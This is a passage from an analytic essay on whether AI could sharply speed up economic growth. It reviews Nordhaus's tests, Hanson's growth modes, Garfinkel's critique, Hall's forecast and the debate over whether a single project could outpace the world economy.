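| Expected before an acceleration | What the American data show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending moves towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Across 89 kinds of consumer spending, 1929–2012, it moved slightly away from them | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
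| Capital's share of income rises | It has risen by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, at an increasing pace | Their relative price fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly in all three periods | Negative |
| Information makes up more of all capital | Software rose from almost nothing in 1960 to 1.6% in 2012, and research from 1.5% to 3.6% | Positive |
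| Wages grow faster | They grew by 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Even the two positive results put an acceleration far away. Nordhaus counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity, which his simulation reaches when capital earns about 80% of income. At the pace Nordhaus found since 2000, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to become dominant. As a rough update, Jones and Tonetti's figures show capital's share of income in American private business rising from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, or about 0.4 points a year. That is no faster than Nordhaus found, and at this rate the share would reach 80% around 2120.

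Poor measurement could hide some progress. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy 77% of information technology, and that any benefit to them should show up in their output. Consumers' purchases of information technology come to about 2.5% of the economy. If statisticians underestimated the annual improvement in these products by 10 percentage points, they would underestimate national productivity growth by about 0.25 points. (Nordhaus's 2015 paper gives 0.025, apparently a slip.) That error would be noticeable, but far too small to hide the beginning of 20% growth.

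The tests are better evidence about the past than about AI. They show that the computers of 1960 to 2014 were not good enough substitutes for other inputs to speed up the economy. A machine that can do most of what a person does would be a much better substitute for labour than a spreadsheet is, so σ could change. Nordhaus's extrapolations assume that the trends continue, which people who expect an acceleration deny.

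### Building data centres and using AI

Faster national growth would not by itself show that AI had made the economy more productive, because national accounts count building a data centre as output whether or not anyone later benefits from it. Suppose investment in AI rises from 1% of a country's output to 1.7% in one year. The rise adds at most 0.7 percentage points to that year's growth, and less if some of the money goes on imported chips. If investment then stays at 1.7%, it adds almost nothing to growth the following year. An investment boom can therefore raise growth for a few years without any lasting acceleration.

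Gains from using AI should appear in output per hour of work, though some could go unmeasured while firms reorganise, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, income per person was already growing by more than 4% a year in 2020, about twice the long-run American rate. The United States was therefore not on that path in 2020, though faster automation could still put it on a similar one later.

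### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson avoids the question of σ by basing his forecast on a much longer history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted growth curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. For most of that period nobody recorded output, so the estimates rely on population figures and on the assumption that most people lived near subsistence. His preferred fit has three eras, with the growth rate rising more than a hundredfold from each era to the next. This pattern suggests that after another such jump, the economy could double every one to two weeks.

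The same data also support a very different forecast. Hanson tried a simpler model that adds up four exponentials, including an intermediate one between farming and industry. It fits history almost as well as the preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it contains smaller jumps in the growth rate as well as large ones. Depending on which of these the next jump resembles, the economy would double about every 18 days, every five weeks, every year or every four years, compared with about every ten days in the preferred model.

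Hanson's preferred model also implies that industrial growth has not finished speeding up. The model gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, while the world economy has recently doubled about every 15. Hanson explained the gap by saying the world was still in the middle of a long transition. If so, the growth rate should have been rising, but he wrote in a later article for IEEE Spectrum that growth from 1950 to 2003 was relatively steady, with little sign of recent acceleration.

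The early data may be too poor for any such fit. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel traced one widely used set of population estimates, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He was examining the rival theory that growth had accelerated smoothly, along a hyperbola, since farming began, and he found the evidence at least as consistent with a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution. One reader replied that three separate exponentials need more adjustable numbers than a smooth curve does, and that they are a poor fit to the better data available since 1500. Even the number of past jumps is disputed, so their sizes are a weak basis for predicting another. Hanson is suitably cautious in the abstract of a later version of his paper, where he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

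Hanson has also estimated the effect of machine intelligence from an economic model rather than from past jumps in growth. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias quotes his result that the world economy would grow by 45% a year instead of 4.3%, and double every 18 months. This tenfold increase in the growth rate is far below the 60-fold to 250-fold range he takes from history.

### Hall's smaller jump

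J. Storrs Hall accepts the pattern of jumps in economic growth but expects the next one to be smaller. In his essay for the Foresight Institute, he puts the jumps at 250-fold for farming and 60-fold for industry. The second is about a quarter of the first, so he assumes the next will be a quarter of the second, or 15-fold. That would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to one, close to the pace of computing. He therefore forecasts that growth will rise to between 70% and 100% a year. He expects the change to take about a decade and to come in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s.

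Hall describes part of his reasoning as "a shot in the dark", and the ratio between two past jumps is weak evidence for a forecast. In Hanson's preferred model, the jumps are about 246-fold and 144-fold, so the same method gives a next jump of about 84-fold and a doubling time of four weeks.

His stronger argument is that information technology will extend to most physical and intellectual work, which would bring its share of production close to 100%. The central calculation shows how much growth depends on that share. If information technology grew by 70% a year and had a fixed 90% share, while everything else grew by 2%, output would grow by about 63%. If everything else were a weak link that limited output, information technology's share would fall and growth would drop back towards 2%.

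Hanson reaches a similar condition in his article for IEEE Spectrum by considering each sector's share of the economy. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up only a small part of a rich economy, so he argues that no improvement confined to one of them could bring about a new era. He says the same of advanced nanotechnology, since it would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was then less than 10% of the American economy. Wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries, so he concludes that only an invention that replaces or greatly improves human labour would affect a large enough share.

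Hanson compares human tasks to land and machine tasks to a rising sea. While the sea rises up a steep shore, machines take over a few tasks at a time and often make the remaining human work more valuable. If the land then levels into a plateau, a small further rise floods a huge number of tasks at once. If this picture is right, decades of steady 2% growth are no evidence against a sudden change. But Hanson expects a plateau because he imagines machines that copy human brains and so have roughly human abilities at most tasks. Current AI is far more uneven, much stronger in mathematics than in judging which research is worth publishing, so machines may be taking over different tasks at very different times.

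### One project or the whole economy

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a new era that began in one place would stay there long enough for one project to overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve itself too quickly for others to catch up. Hanson expected tools, ideas and products to spread through trade and imitation, so that many firms and countries would speed up together.

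Weak links make Hanson's case more likely, because a project that needs chips, electricity, land and buildings from other firms can grow only as fast as they supply them, unless it learns to make those things itself. As the project's demand grows, its suppliers also gain money and know-how. If it could make everything it needed, it would have less reason to trade, and Yudkowsky's case would be more likely. Whether a self-copying factory can keep growing exponentially also depends on whether it can make everything it needs.

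Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, grants that factories able to copy themselves could give their first owner a large and sudden advantage. The size of the advantage depends on how expensive production was just before. How suddenly it appears depends on the copying time, how far ahead the owner is, and whether designs for useful products already exist. A company six months ahead of its rivals would have 1.4 times its original capacity when they start if its factories double every year, but 64 times if they double every month. A lead that hardly matters at today's pace could therefore become decisive if growth were fast enough.

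Hanson's paper on growth modes gives a reason to expect most bursts to stay small. Many processes grow much faster than the economy, he writes, but they almost always slow down when the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match. Such a process might be visible long before it shows up in total growth. Hanson's tentative example is the number of scientific publications, which Hall also noticed doubling every 15 years. That growth began when world output still took about a century to double.

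The reader who replied to Garfinkel gives the modern example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. By the time it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and one or two years later it adds 10. But if it starts at 0.1% and its share doubles every 18 months, it takes ten years to reach 10%, and at first it adds only about 0.05 points, too little for anyone to find in national statistics. At 1% it adds about half a point, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year, and it is then only five years from 10%. The reader still thought a very abrupt acceleration unlikely, because the automated part would depend on the rest of the economy. People would therefore get some warning from national figures, but they would get it several years earlier if they tracked the fast-growing sector's share of the economy.
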